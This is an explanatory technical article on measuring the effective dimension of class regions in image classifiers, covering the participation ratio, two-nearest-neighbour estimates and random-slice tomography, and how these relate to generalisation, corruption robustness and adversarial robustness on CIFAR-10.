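# Class-manifold dimension, generalisation and adversarial robustness in trained classifiers

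## Class regions, dimension and robustness: the basic terms

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Today it is usually a neural network, which has many adjustable weights that are set by training on examples. The images to which a trained network assigns a high probability of belonging to a given class form a region in the space of possible images. Researchers have tried to measure the dimension of these regions, roughly the number of directions in which they extend a long way, to learn whether it predicts how well a network handles pictures outside its training set and how easily small changes to a picture cause it to misclassify the picture.

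### From pixels to class regions

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. This number is the input dimension, D. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, D is 150,528. The last step of the network, called softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the K classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

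Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class k on input x. The class region for k, at a confidence threshold $p_0$, is the set

$$S_k = \{x : p_k(x) > p_0\}.$$

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) calls this set a class manifold, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls it a perceptual manifold. Membership depends only on the network's output, so an input that looks like random noise belongs to the "cat" region if the network gives "cat" a high enough probability.

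Fort and colleagues mostly use a threshold of 50%, because a class with more than half of the probability must be the predicted one, and they sometimes use 25% or 75%. Salvatore and colleagues use 90% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for ImageNet. A higher threshold always gives a smaller region inside the original one, but how much smaller depends on the network. Salvatore and colleagues point out that, on correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, standard networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, while networks hardened against attack have 60% to 70%. At a threshold of 90%, the region of a hardened network therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly.

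### Generalisation, corruption and attack

The generalisation gap is a network's error rate on new data minus its error rate on its training data. If the network has perfect training accuracy, the gap equals its error rate on new data. For example, a network with enough capacity can reach 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels. On new images it can do no better than chance, which is 10%, so the gap is about 90 percentage points.

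New data in this sense come from the same source as the training data, but a classifier in use also receives images that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. These distortions are not designed to fool a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of them, and supplies 75 for ImageNet (15 types at five levels of severity each). CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent test for CIFAR-10.

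An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a network misclassify an input. Given an image $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the network predict a class other than $c^*$ for $x+\delta$, without changing any pixel value by more than a limit $\epsilon$. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values by at most eight steps, which people often cannot see. A standard attack repeatedly computes how the network's error responds to each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, and pulls the result back inside the limit.

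The size of a change to an image explains little of its effect on classification. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest perturbation within the CIFAR-10 limit moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value moves it about 2.77. A network may still classify the noisy image correctly and fail on the attacked one, because the attacker chooses the direction. Corruption robustness is an average over many changes, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst change within the limit.

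Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the attacked images. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where L is the training loss, y is the correct label and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The defence has a price. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled figures for 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks. On average they classified 87.49% of unaltered test images correctly, and 53.44% under attack at 8/255. Ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture did better on unaltered images by 7.59 percentage points on average. Without the defence, however, there may be no robustness at all: one standard network in the study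 by Salvatore and colleagues has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

Those figures under attack are robust accuracies. In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can check every perturbation, so evaluators run a set of strong attacks, usually the four-part AutoAttack, and count an image as robust when all of them fail. A better attack might still succeed on that image, so the measured figure is an upper bound. For example, MeanSparse, a network near the top of the public RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network now ranked first.

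### Why ordinary dimension cannot distinguish networks

A class region has ordinary dimension D, the same as the input space, although the word "manifold" suggests something thinner, like a curved sheet. Suppose that the threshold is 90% and that some input x has a probability of 93%. The network is a continuous function, so a sufficiently small change to x changes the probability by less than three percentage points. Every input within some small distance r of x therefore also belongs to the region. These inputs form a D-dimensional ball, so the region that contains them must also have dimension D.

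A set with this property at every point is called an open set. If a function is continuous, the inputs it maps into an open set also form an open set. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) applies this general result to classifiers. Limiting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 makes no real difference, because a region that touches the edge of that range still contains a full ball just inside that edge. The architecture does not matter either, because convolutions, the usual activation functions, normalisation and softmax are all continuous.

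The inequality in the definition affects the region's dimension. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that the inputs with a probability of exactly 90% form a surface of dimension D − 1 wherever the probability has a non-zero gradient. The inputs above 90% fill the space on one side of that surface.

Every non-empty class region of every CIFAR-10 network has ordinary dimension 3,072, regardless of the network's accuracy or robustness. Predicting either from dimension therefore requires an effective dimension, which measures how many directions a set is large in. For example, an ellipsoid with ten semi-axes of length 1 and 3,062 of length 0.001 has ordinary dimension 3,072, because it contains a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 0.001. But for most practical purposes it is ten-dimensional, so a useful effective dimension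 should be close to 10.

There are several ways to define the dimension of a class region. Fort and colleagues test how often random flat slices of input space meet the region. Salvatore and colleagues sample points from the region and apply two formulas, the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) starts from the covariance matrix of the samples, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ give the variance of the samples along D perpendicular directions. It is

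$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The PR is 4 if four eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is non-zero. For eigenvalues 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 12² / (81 + 3) = 144/84, or about 1.7, because the samples spread in four directions but most of the variance is along one. Points spread evenly through a four-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes 3, 1, 1 and 1 have eigenvalues in these proportions.

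The thin ellipsoid above has a PR of 10.006, so its short axes barely affect the PR. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe this tolerance of small eigenvalues as the advantage of the PR over matrix rank, which rises by one for each extra direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, however small. Thousands of small directions can still raise the PR substantially. If the 3,062 short semi-axes have length 0.1 instead of 0.001, the PR rises from about 10 to about 160.

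Size has no effect on the PR, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. A ball of radius 0.001 and a ball of radius 1 both have a PR of D. A region with a high PR is therefore round, but may take up little of the input space.

Too few samples make the measured PR too low. When each sample includes all D values, the approximation that Chun and colleagues derive simplifies to 1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR(true), where N is the number of samples. With 3,000 samples, a true PR of 3,000 would be measured as about 1,500. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues draw for CIFAR-10 networks, the same PR would be underestimated by about 0.3%.

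The choice of definition makes a much larger difference. For the photographs in a single CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, that the PR is 260, and that the effective dimension, as defined in their own theory, is 4.5. Salvatore and colleagues report a PR of about 10 for the same kind of photographs. The values 98 and 260 cannot both come from the same eigenvalues, because if 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, the PR can be at most 98/0.81, or about 121. Dimension figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

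### The two-nearest-neighbour estimate

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN), which uses only distances between samples. For each sample, let $r_1$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to its second-nearest, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$.

The ratio carries information about dimension because the volume of a ball of radius r grows as $r^d$ in d dimensions. Take the ball around a sample that just reaches its second-nearest neighbour. If the samples have even density there, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside that ball. The chance that it lies within a fraction 1/m of the radius is $m^{-d}$, and this is also the chance that $\mu$ exceeds m. The share of samples with a ratio of at most $\mu$ is then $F(\mu) = 1 -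 \mu^{-d}$, which rearranges to

$$d = -\frac{\log\left(1 - F(\mu)\right)}{\log \mu}.$$

In practice one sorts the measured ratios, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$, and takes the slope of the best-fit line through the origin. A shorter version uses only the median ratio, where F is one half, and gives d = log 2 / log(median $\mu$). The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500, because in high dimensions nearly all the neighbours of a point are at nearly the same distance.

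The derivation requires even density out to the second neighbour, so neighbours must be close compared with the size of the region. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is about a million times for d = 20 and infeasible for d = 500. With fewer samples, the edges and overall shape of the region distort the ratios, and the estimate usually comes out too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the shortfall grows sharply as the true dimension rises. Because of this shortfall, Salvatore and colleagues present their 2NN figures as lower bounds; their estimates were still rising even with a million samples. The bound is only an observed tendency, and it can fail at low dimension. In tests up to dimension 20, Facco and colleagues found overestimates for sets with sharp boundaries.

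As the number of samples grows, 2NN measures a class region at smaller scales. Facco and colleagues demonstrated this effect on a flat two-dimensional sheet with very slight noise added in 20 other directions. With around 1,000 points the estimate was 2, and with more points it rose as the gaps between them shrank towards the scale of the noise. A class region is thick in all D directions at a small enough scale, so if the samples cover the whole region, unlimited sampling would bring the estimate to 3,072 for every CIFAR-10 network. Any difference in 2NN between two networks therefore reflects the shape of their class regions at the scale of the gaps between samples.

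### The two findings in dispute

Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli co-wrote both main studies, which report opposite relationships between the dimension of class regions and robustness. In 2022, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions tend to be more accurate on new images and more robust to noise and other corruptions. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with lower-dimensional class regions tend to be more accurate under adversarial attack.

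## Measuring a class region with random slices of input space

Fort and colleagues' Subspace Tomography Method estimates the effective dimension of a class region from how easily a random flat slice of input space intersects it. A slice of dimension d is a line if d = 1, a plane if d = 2, and the whole D-dimensional input space if d = D. A region that extends far in many directions is easy to intersect, even with a low-dimensional slice.

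### When two flat sets meet

The idea is simplest when the target is itself flat. Two random lines almost always cross in a plane but miss in three-dimensional space, where a random line and a random plane almost always meet. In general, two random flat sets of dimensions d and n in D-dimensional space meet if d + n is at least D and miss otherwise. The exceptions, such as parallel lines in a plane, have probability zero.

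The rule comes from counting unknowns. A point in both the slice and the target must satisfy D equations, one for each coordinate. There are d + n unknowns, because d numbers fix a position in the slice and n fix a position in the target. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule for slices with a random direction and a random Gaussian offset. The probability that the slice meets the target jumps from 0 to 1 at d = D − n, the codimension of the target.

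One can therefore find the dimension of an unknown flat set by raising d until the slices start to meet it. If this happens at d = 30 in a space of D = 3,072 dimensions, the set has dimension n = 3,042. Fort and colleagues also derive the expected distance between a slice and the set when they don't meet. It is proportional to $\sqrt{(D-n-d)/D}$, so it shrinks to zero as d approaches $D-n$, and their simulations agree with the formula.

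### The search inside a slice

A class region is not flat and has no simple formula, so Fort and colleagues search each slice numerically. They pick a training image $X_0$ from a class other than the target class k. They then draw d random directions, perpendicular to each other and of unit length, which form the rows of a matrix M. Every point in the slice has the form

$$X(\theta) = X_0 + \theta M,$$

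where $\theta$ is a list of d numbers. The search begins at $\theta = 0$, which is the training image itself. The optimiser Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, then changes $\theta$ step by step to reduce the loss $-\log p_k(X(\theta))$, which raises the probability of the target class. The weights of the network stay fixed, and only the input changes. At the end of the search, Fort and colleagues record the probability of class k.

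For each value of d they typically run ten such searches, each with a new image and new directions. The probability reached rises with d, and they fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$p(d) = a + \frac{b}{1 + (c/d)^{1/s}}.$$

The curve starts near a at low d and levels off at a + b. The parameter c is the dimension at which it is halfway up, and s controls how gradual the rise is. Fort and colleagues leave both levels free because some networks have no inputs with a probability near 100% for a particular class, while in other cases a search along a single line already gets above 10%. The cutting-plane dimension, d*, is the value of d at which the fitted curve crosses 50%:

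$$d^* = c\left(\frac{0.5-a}{a+b-0.5}\right)^{s}.$$

If the curve runs from 0 to 1, d* is c. The region's estimated effective dimension is then D − d*. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% gives a smaller region and so a higher d*. The same procedure works for boundaries between classes. With a target of 50% for each of two classes, the search looks for inputs on the border between them.

The fitted curve can reach 50% because every search ended near 50%, or because half ended near 100% and the rest near zero. In the second case, a slice of dimension d* has an even chance of success, and reliable success takes more dimensions. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, had earlier applied the method to network weights, searching for settings with low training loss. They used a stricter rule, which required at least 90% of searches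 to succeed.

A search can also fail in a slice that does meet the region, because gradient descent may get stuck. The measured success rate is then too low, so d* is too high and D − d* underestimates the effective dimension. If gradient descent works better on one network than on another, their d* values may differ even though their class regions are equally large.

Fort and colleagues also found that d* was consistent between two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Taking the starting images from a different source made no difference. Slices whose directions each changed only one colour value gave a somewhat higher d*, but the effect disappeared once each direction changed even a few values.

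### Gaussian width and Gordon's theorem

The rule for flat sets does not carry over directly to class regions. A class region has ordinary dimension D, and so codimension zero, which means even a single random point has some chance of lying inside it. Class regions differ in how small that chance is and in how fast it grows when the point is replaced by a line, a plane and so on. To describe these differences, Fort and colleagues replace ordinary dimension with a measure of width.

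They begin by projecting the region onto a sphere. If a flat slice through $X_0$ contains another point x, it also contains the whole straight line through $X_0$ and x. Whether the slice meets the region therefore depends only on the directions in which the region lies as seen from $X_0$. Each point x of the region can be moved along its line of sight to distance 1:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \frac{x - X_0}{\|x - X_0\|}.$$

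Projecting the class region onto the unit sphere around $X_0$ gives a set S, the directions from $X_0$ that lead to some point of the region. A slice through $X_0$ meets the region exactly when it meets S.

The Gaussian width of S is

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_g \max_{u \in S} \; g \cdot u,$$

where g is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers. In other words, one draws a random g, finds how far S extends along it, and averages over many draws. A single point has a width of zero. If S is the full unit sphere of an n-dimensional subspace, the maximum is the length of the part of g that lies in that subspace, which is about $\sqrt{n}$. The squared width is then about n. For this reason Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension of a class region, seen from $X_0$, as $w(S)^2$.

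A theorem that the mathematician Yehoram Gordon published in 1988 connects this width to random slices. Take a random slice of dimension d through the centre of the sphere, and let k = D − d. If w(S) is less than a number $a_k$, which is just below $\sqrt{k}$, then

$$\Pr(\text{slice misses } S) \;\ge\; 1 - 3.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_k - w(S))^2}{18}\right).$$

Slices therefore tend to miss S when $w(S)^2$ is well below $D - d$. Setting the two equal gives the threshold $d^* = D - w(S)^2$, which has the same form as the rule for flat sets.

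*Compressive classification and the rare eclipse problem* (2014) derives this condition from an earlier theorem of Gordon's. A slice of dimension d consists of the points at which k random linear functions are all zero. Let P be the matrix of these functions, with independent standard normal entries. The slice misses S if Pu has positive length for every u in S. For one fixed u, this length is typically about $\sqrt{k}$. Gordon's theorem shows that the smallest length over S is, on average, at least $\lambda_k - w(S)$, where $\lambda_k$ is the expected length of a vector of k independent standard normal numbers and is close to $\sqrt{k}$. If $\sqrt{k}$ exceeds w(S) by a clear margin, the smallest length is almost certainly positive, so the slice almost certainly misses S.

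Gordon's bound gives a weaker guarantee than the formula for d* implies. If half of all 30-dimensional slices meet a class region of a CIFAR-10 network, the formula gives an effective dimension of 3,042, but the bound, with its constants included, implies only that $w(S)^2$ is at least about 2,420.

Gordon's theorem also lets us infer a large width from frequent hits, but not a small width from frequent misses. For example, if S is a finite set of points spread very densely over the whole sphere, its squared width is close to D, yet a random slice of any dimension below D misses every point. The converse does hold if S is convex on the sphere, meaning that S contains the shortest arc between any two of its points. In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) prove that random slices meet such a set with high probability once d is far enough above the threshold. In 3,072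 dimensions, a 99% guarantee requires d to be about 384 above the threshold. Larsen and colleagues point out that if S is not convex, the guarantee covers only its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains S.

A class region need not be convex and may well consist of many separate pieces. A high d* may therefore mean that the region is narrow, that it is fragmented, or that the searches failed.

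### What a near-full dimension looks like

A circular cone is a convenient example because its effective dimension has a simple formula. Suppose the cone's tip is at the starting image and the angle between its axis and its side is α. Amelunxen and colleagues show that its statistical dimension, which is nearly equal to the squared Gaussian width, is $D\sin^2\alpha$ to within about 1.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. Among all the directions in a random d-dimensional slice, the one closest to the cone's axis makes an angle with it whose cosine is about $\sqrt{d/D}$. The slice enters the cone if this cosine is at least cos α, so

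$$d^* \approx D\cos^2\alpha = D - D\sin^2\alpha.$$

For D = 3,072, a d* of 30 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Only about one random direction in 50 million lies inside this cone, although a 90-degree cone would fill half of the input space. The fraction is so small because, in high dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given axis. The table gives the figures for other values of d*.

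| d* | Effective dimension | Half-angle of the cone | Chance that a random direction lies inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,069 | 88° | 4% |
| 30 | 3,042 | 84° | 1 in 50 million |
| 300 | 2,772 | 72° | about 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 45° | about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴ |

A class region can thus have an effective dimension of 99% of D even if random sampling would practically never find it. Gradient descent can still find the region if the slice meets it, because the gradient can lead the search there.

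The success rate rises fairly gradually with d when d* is small. For the cone with a d* of 30, it is about 7% for 20-dimensional slices, 47% for 30-dimensional slices and 88% for 40-dimensional slices. With ten searches for each d, small differences in d* between networks may be due to chance.

### Why d* contains no distance

The projection keeps only directions, so it loses the distance between the starting image and the region. If a region fills all the space beyond a flat boundary, every line through the starting image reaches it unless the line is parallel to the boundary. A random line therefore reaches it with probability 1, whether the boundary is 0.01 or 1,000 away from the image. If every point of a region moves to ten times its original distance from the starting image in the same direction, S doesn't change, so d* doesn't either.

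Distance matters if the region keeps its size as it moves away. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking into the night sky in a random direction, where you are more likely to see the moon if it is closer. A ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R looks like a cone with sin α = r/R, so its effective dimension d* is about $D\,r^2/R^2$. In 3,072 dimensions this is 768 at a distance of two radii and about 31 at a distance of ten. Because the formula depends on r and R only through their ratio, a small ball nearby and a large ball far away can have the same d*.

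For an ellipsoid with semi-axes $r_i$, Larsen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the effective dimension:

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}.$$

An axis much longer than R adds almost 1 to the sum, and a much shorter one adds almost nothing. The effective dimension is therefore roughly the number of axes that are long compared with the viewing distance. The participation ratio compares the spread in different directions with each other, so it does not depend on a viewing point. Larsen and colleagues tested their theory on simulated ellipsoids in which half of the axes were long and half were short. As expected, searches began to succeed when the slice had about half as many dimensions as the whole space.

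Adversarial robustness depends on the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network assigns to a wrong class, which d* does not measure. An attacker needs this distance to be within a small fixed limit. Two networks can have the same d* for every class even if nearly all images are within that limit in one network and almost none are in the other.

The result can change greatly with the viewing point, the point that the slices pass through. Araya and colleagues define a similar number, the smallest dimension at which a random slice meets a set with probability one, but their slices have random offsets that can be arbitrarily large. In three-dimensional space this number is 1 for a plane and 3 for the surface of a sphere, although both surfaces are two-dimensional. It equals the full dimension of the space for every bounded set, because some slices always pass too far away to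 meet the set. If the slices had to pass through a point inside the sphere, the number would be 1, because every line through such a point crosses the surface. Araya and colleagues conclude that the number depends on the set's global geometry, not only on its local codimension. Fort and colleagues reduce the dependence on the viewing point by averaging over many starting images, so their d* describes how large a region looks from typical photographs of other classes.

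### A classifier that has learned nothing

Class regions can have a nearly full effective dimension even in an untrained classifier. The calculation below is original and can be checked with a short simulation. It uses a linear classifier with ten classes, in which class k has the raw score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ and the scores pass through softmax. The entries of the weight vectors $w_k$ are independent random normal numbers. Because these weights are unrelated to the task, the classifier's expected accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Inputs may take any real values.

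Inside a slice, the score of class k is $v_k \cdot \theta + c_k$, where $v_k = M w_k$ is the class's weight vector projected onto the slice and $c_k$ is the score at the starting image. The ten projected vectors are points in d dimensions, and their convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

The probability of class k can get arbitrarily close to 1 exactly when its projected vector $v_k$ is a corner of the hull. If $v_k$ is a corner, it extends further than the other nine vectors in some direction, and as $\theta$ moves in that direction, the score of class k grows faster than every other score. If $v_k$ is not a corner, it is a weighted average of the other vectors. In every direction, at least one other score grows at least as fast as that of class k, so the probability of class k stays below some ceiling less than 1.

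The success rate now depends only on how many of the ten points are corners:

- On a line, the projected vectors are ten numbers, and the corners are the largest and the smallest. Each class is equally likely to be one of them, so a search succeeds one time in five.
- In a plane, on average about 5.5 of the ten random points are corners, so the success rate is 55%.
- In three dimensions, the average is about 8.2 corners and the success rate is 82%.
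- In nine dimensions, ten random points form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in a plane. All ten are corners, and every search can succeed.

The success rates can only be higher at a threshold of 50%. A class whose vector is not a corner may still pass 50% on a limited part of the slice if its score at the starting image is high enough. This classifier's d* is therefore at most about 2, and the effective dimension of its class regions is about 3,070 out of 3,072.

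The dimensions above 3,000 that Fort and colleagues report for a well-trained network are thus not evidence of skill in themselves, since a linear classifier with random weights has even higher ones. Nine-dimensional slices are also enough for a trained linear classifier with ten classes, unless its weight vectors lie in a flat set of fewer than nine dimensions. If a ten-class network has a d* well above 9, either it does not behave linearly across the slices or some of the searches failed. A lower d* may therefore mean that a network's output is closer to linear over long distances, which is a different property from accuracy.

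This comparison places no limits on the inputs. Neither does the published method, since $\theta$ can take any real values and the paper mentions no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Such a limit would matter even at moderate distances. On a straight path from a uniformly grey image in a random direction, the first colour value typically leaves this range after a distance of about 7, and the input is then no longer a valid image. If the search had to stay within the range, some slices that now succeed would fail, and d* would rise. It might rise more for some networks than for others, because their class regions may lie at different distances from the starting images.

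## Training experiments: higher dimension with better generalisation

Fort and colleagues used the cutting-plane dimension d* to compare networks that differed in one respect, such as the number of training images or layer width. In most comparisons, the network that was more accurate on new images had a lower d*, which means its class regions had a higher dimension. Averaging the outputs of several networks was an exception, since it raised accuracy but lowered the dimension of the class regions.

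### The baseline network

Most of the experiments use ResNet20, a small 20-layer convolutional network. Fort and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and it classified more than 90% of test images correctly. All ten of its class regions had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072, so d* was below 72 for each. They also report dimensions of 3,000 and above for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, on which the same architecture was only about 67% accurate.

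Even a linear classifier with random weights has high-dimensional class regions, so the evidence comes from differences in dimension between networks. These differences matter only if they are larger than those between training runs of the same network. Fort and colleagues compared two runs and found consistent d* values, both for single classes and for the border regions between two, three or four classes, but two runs give only a rough idea of the normal variation.

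The table shows the direction of each result.

| Change | Accuracy on new images | Dimension of class regions |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Up | Up |
| Real labels instead of shuffled ones | Up | Up |
| Wider layers | Up | Up |
| More training | Normally up | Down, then up |
| More networks in an ensemble | Up | Down |

### Training set size

Fort and colleagues trained ResNets on 250, 500, 1,500, 5,000, 15,000 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with two networks for each size. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its own training images, so they differed in accuracy only on new images.

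The value of d* fell in all ten classes as the training set grew. The dimension of the class regions rose from far below 3,072 with 250 training images (about 25 per class) to close to 3,072 with 50,000. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images (such as shifted or mirrored ones), lowered d* further.

Fort and colleagues suggest that when a network is trained on few images, its class regions consist of separate, lower-dimensional pieces, and that more images let it join these pieces by interpolating between them. This is plausible, because random slices can easily miss a fragmented region, but they did not test whether the pieces join. One could test this by looking for paths between training images of the same class along which the network stays confident.

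### Shuffled labels

In another experiment, Fort and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a ResNet20 until it had learned all of them. This network, which cannot generalise, had a much higher d* than one trained on the real labels, and the same happened on CIFAR-100. The two networks had the same architecture and training images, so the dimension of a class region must depend on how the labels relate to the images.

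Fort and colleagues consider this result consistent with a close link between dimension and generalisation. Low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the random linear classifier is no more accurate, yet its class regions have nearly full dimension. A major difference is that the network trained on shuffled labels has memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, which requires putting similar photographs into different classes. This probably cuts its class regions into small pieces.

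Memorisation does not fully explain low dimension either, because the networks trained on 250 images had the fewest labels to learn and their class regions also had a low dimension (a high d*). A high d* may have two separate causes: arbitrary labels force a network to divide the input space finely, and a small training set does little to make it extend its confident predictions to the space between examples.

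### Network width

The width experiment uses WideResNet-28-K, a 28-layer convolutional network in which K multiplies the number of channels per layer. As K increased, accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images rose, while d* fell both on average over all ten classes and in the individual classes.

One sentence in the appendix states the opposite, that "wider networks have lower class manifold dimensions". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the same paragraph later reports that d* falls and dimension rises with width, and the main text and figure captions agree.

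Width, training set size and label quality all change accuracy and dimension together, so these experiments cannot show that one affects the other. High-dimensional class regions might help a network generalise, or high dimension and good generalisation might both result from some other property of the learned function, such as how smoothly it varies between training images.

Confidence could also distort the comparison. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 2 doesn't change its predicted classes or accuracy, but it enlarges the region with a probability above 50%, which can lower d*. If wider networks or those trained on more data are also more confident, some of the difference in d* may come from confidence alone. Fort and colleagues report no correction for it.

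A stronger test would change the dimension directly while keeping the data, labels and architecture fixed, and check whether accuracy changed. Comparing networks with the same accuracy but different dimensions would also help. Fort and colleagues did neither. Given their results, d* could still be useful for prediction, which requires only a reliable correlation, but the correlation has exceptions in the training-stage and ensemble results.

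### Stage of training

Fort and colleagues also measured d* during training, at thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In the early epochs, d* depended heavily on the random starting weights. After a little training, d* was high and confident regions became very hard to find. It came down again towards the end of training. The dimension of the class regions therefore first fell and then rose.

The late rise in dimension occurred in every class they measured. They tracked ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a simpler network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They do not know what causes the earlier fall, but suggest it may be related to the lasting influence that the first stages of training have on a network, for which there is other evidence.

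Accuracy on new images usually climbs fastest in the first few epochs, so for part of the training, accuracy was probably rising while dimension was falling. Fort and colleagues say that additional training raises both, but only "towards the end". Someone who measured d* once, without knowing how far training had progressed, could not tell whether a high value came from a network early in training or from one trained on too little data.

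### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several independently trained networks that receive the same input, and its output is the average of their predicted probabilities. Fort and colleagues built ensembles from ResNet20 networks trained for 50 epochs each. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, ensembles with more networks had a higher d*, which means their class manifolds had a lower dimension. The dimension of the regions between classes also fell. Of the methods they explored, they found that only ensembling improved performance while lowering dimension.

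Their explanation uses the rule that codimensions add when randomly oriented flat sets intersect. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space each have codimension 1, and they meet in a line, which has codimension 2. If an ensemble is confident only where all N of its members are, and each member's region has codimension c, the ensemble's region should have a codimension of about Nc. If a single network has a d* of 30, an ensemble of five would have a d* of 150 and an effective dimension of 2,922. The measured codimension did grow roughly in proportion to N for small ensembles.

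This model is stricter than the 50% threshold requires. If each network gives class k a probability close to 0 or 1, the average exceeds 50% once slightly more than half of the networks favour k. An ensemble of five needs three networks to agree, rather than all five, so its codimension could be well below 5c. This may limit how far the proportional rule extends to larger ensembles.

Two-dimensional slices of input space support the general idea. For single networks, the slices show long, thin areas of high confidence whose orientation looks fairly random. These areas disappear in the ensembles because the other networks do not share them, so the average probability there is low.

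Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) argued in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from different random starting weights tend to arrive at distinct solutions, and that this diversity helps explain why ensembles work well. The ensemble result is further evidence of such differences, because averaging runs that produced the same probabilities everywhere would leave d* unchanged. The runs produce class regions that have similar dimensions but cover different parts of the input space.

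Most of the inputs that are in a single network's class region but not in the ensemble's are probably unlike any photograph. Independently trained networks usually agree on ordinary test images, so an ensemble can become less confident on many strange inputs while its accuracy improves. This suggests that a large part of a single network's class region has little to do with how well it generalises.

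It also means that d* cannot rank classifiers by accuracy unless we know how they were made. A single ResNet20 has higher-dimensional class regions than an ensemble of ResNet20s, but the ensemble is more accurate. The same problem probably affects corruption robustness. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan describe ensembles as a promising way to improve performance on data that differ from the training set. The general pattern in the 2022 study, however, would predict that ensembles are less robust because their class regions have lower dimension. Fort and colleagues report no corruption test for their ensembles.

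### Noise and other corruptions

For the robustness experiments, Fort and colleagues trained 165 WideResNets, with 15 random initialisations at each of 11 widths from WideResNet-28-2 to WideResNet-28-12. They trained all of them with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image alterations designed to raise accuracy on unaltered images.

The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel of the test images and measured the difference in accuracy between the noisy and original images. Because computing d* for so many networks takes a lot of computation, they compared this difference with the d* of only two classes, class 0 (aeroplanes) and class 1 (cars). Networks with a lower d* lost less accuracy. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions also did better on CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 types of corruption.

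It is unclear how much these networks differed from one another. The main text refers to many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), but the appendix lists a single set of values for all the networks and mentions only width and initialisation as varying. If the appendix is correct, the robustness result may largely repeat the width result, because wider networks have a lower d* and are more accurate, and they may be more robust for reasons unrelated to dimension. There are 15 networks of each width, so checking whether networks with a lower d* are also more robust than others of the same width could help to settle this, but Fort and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

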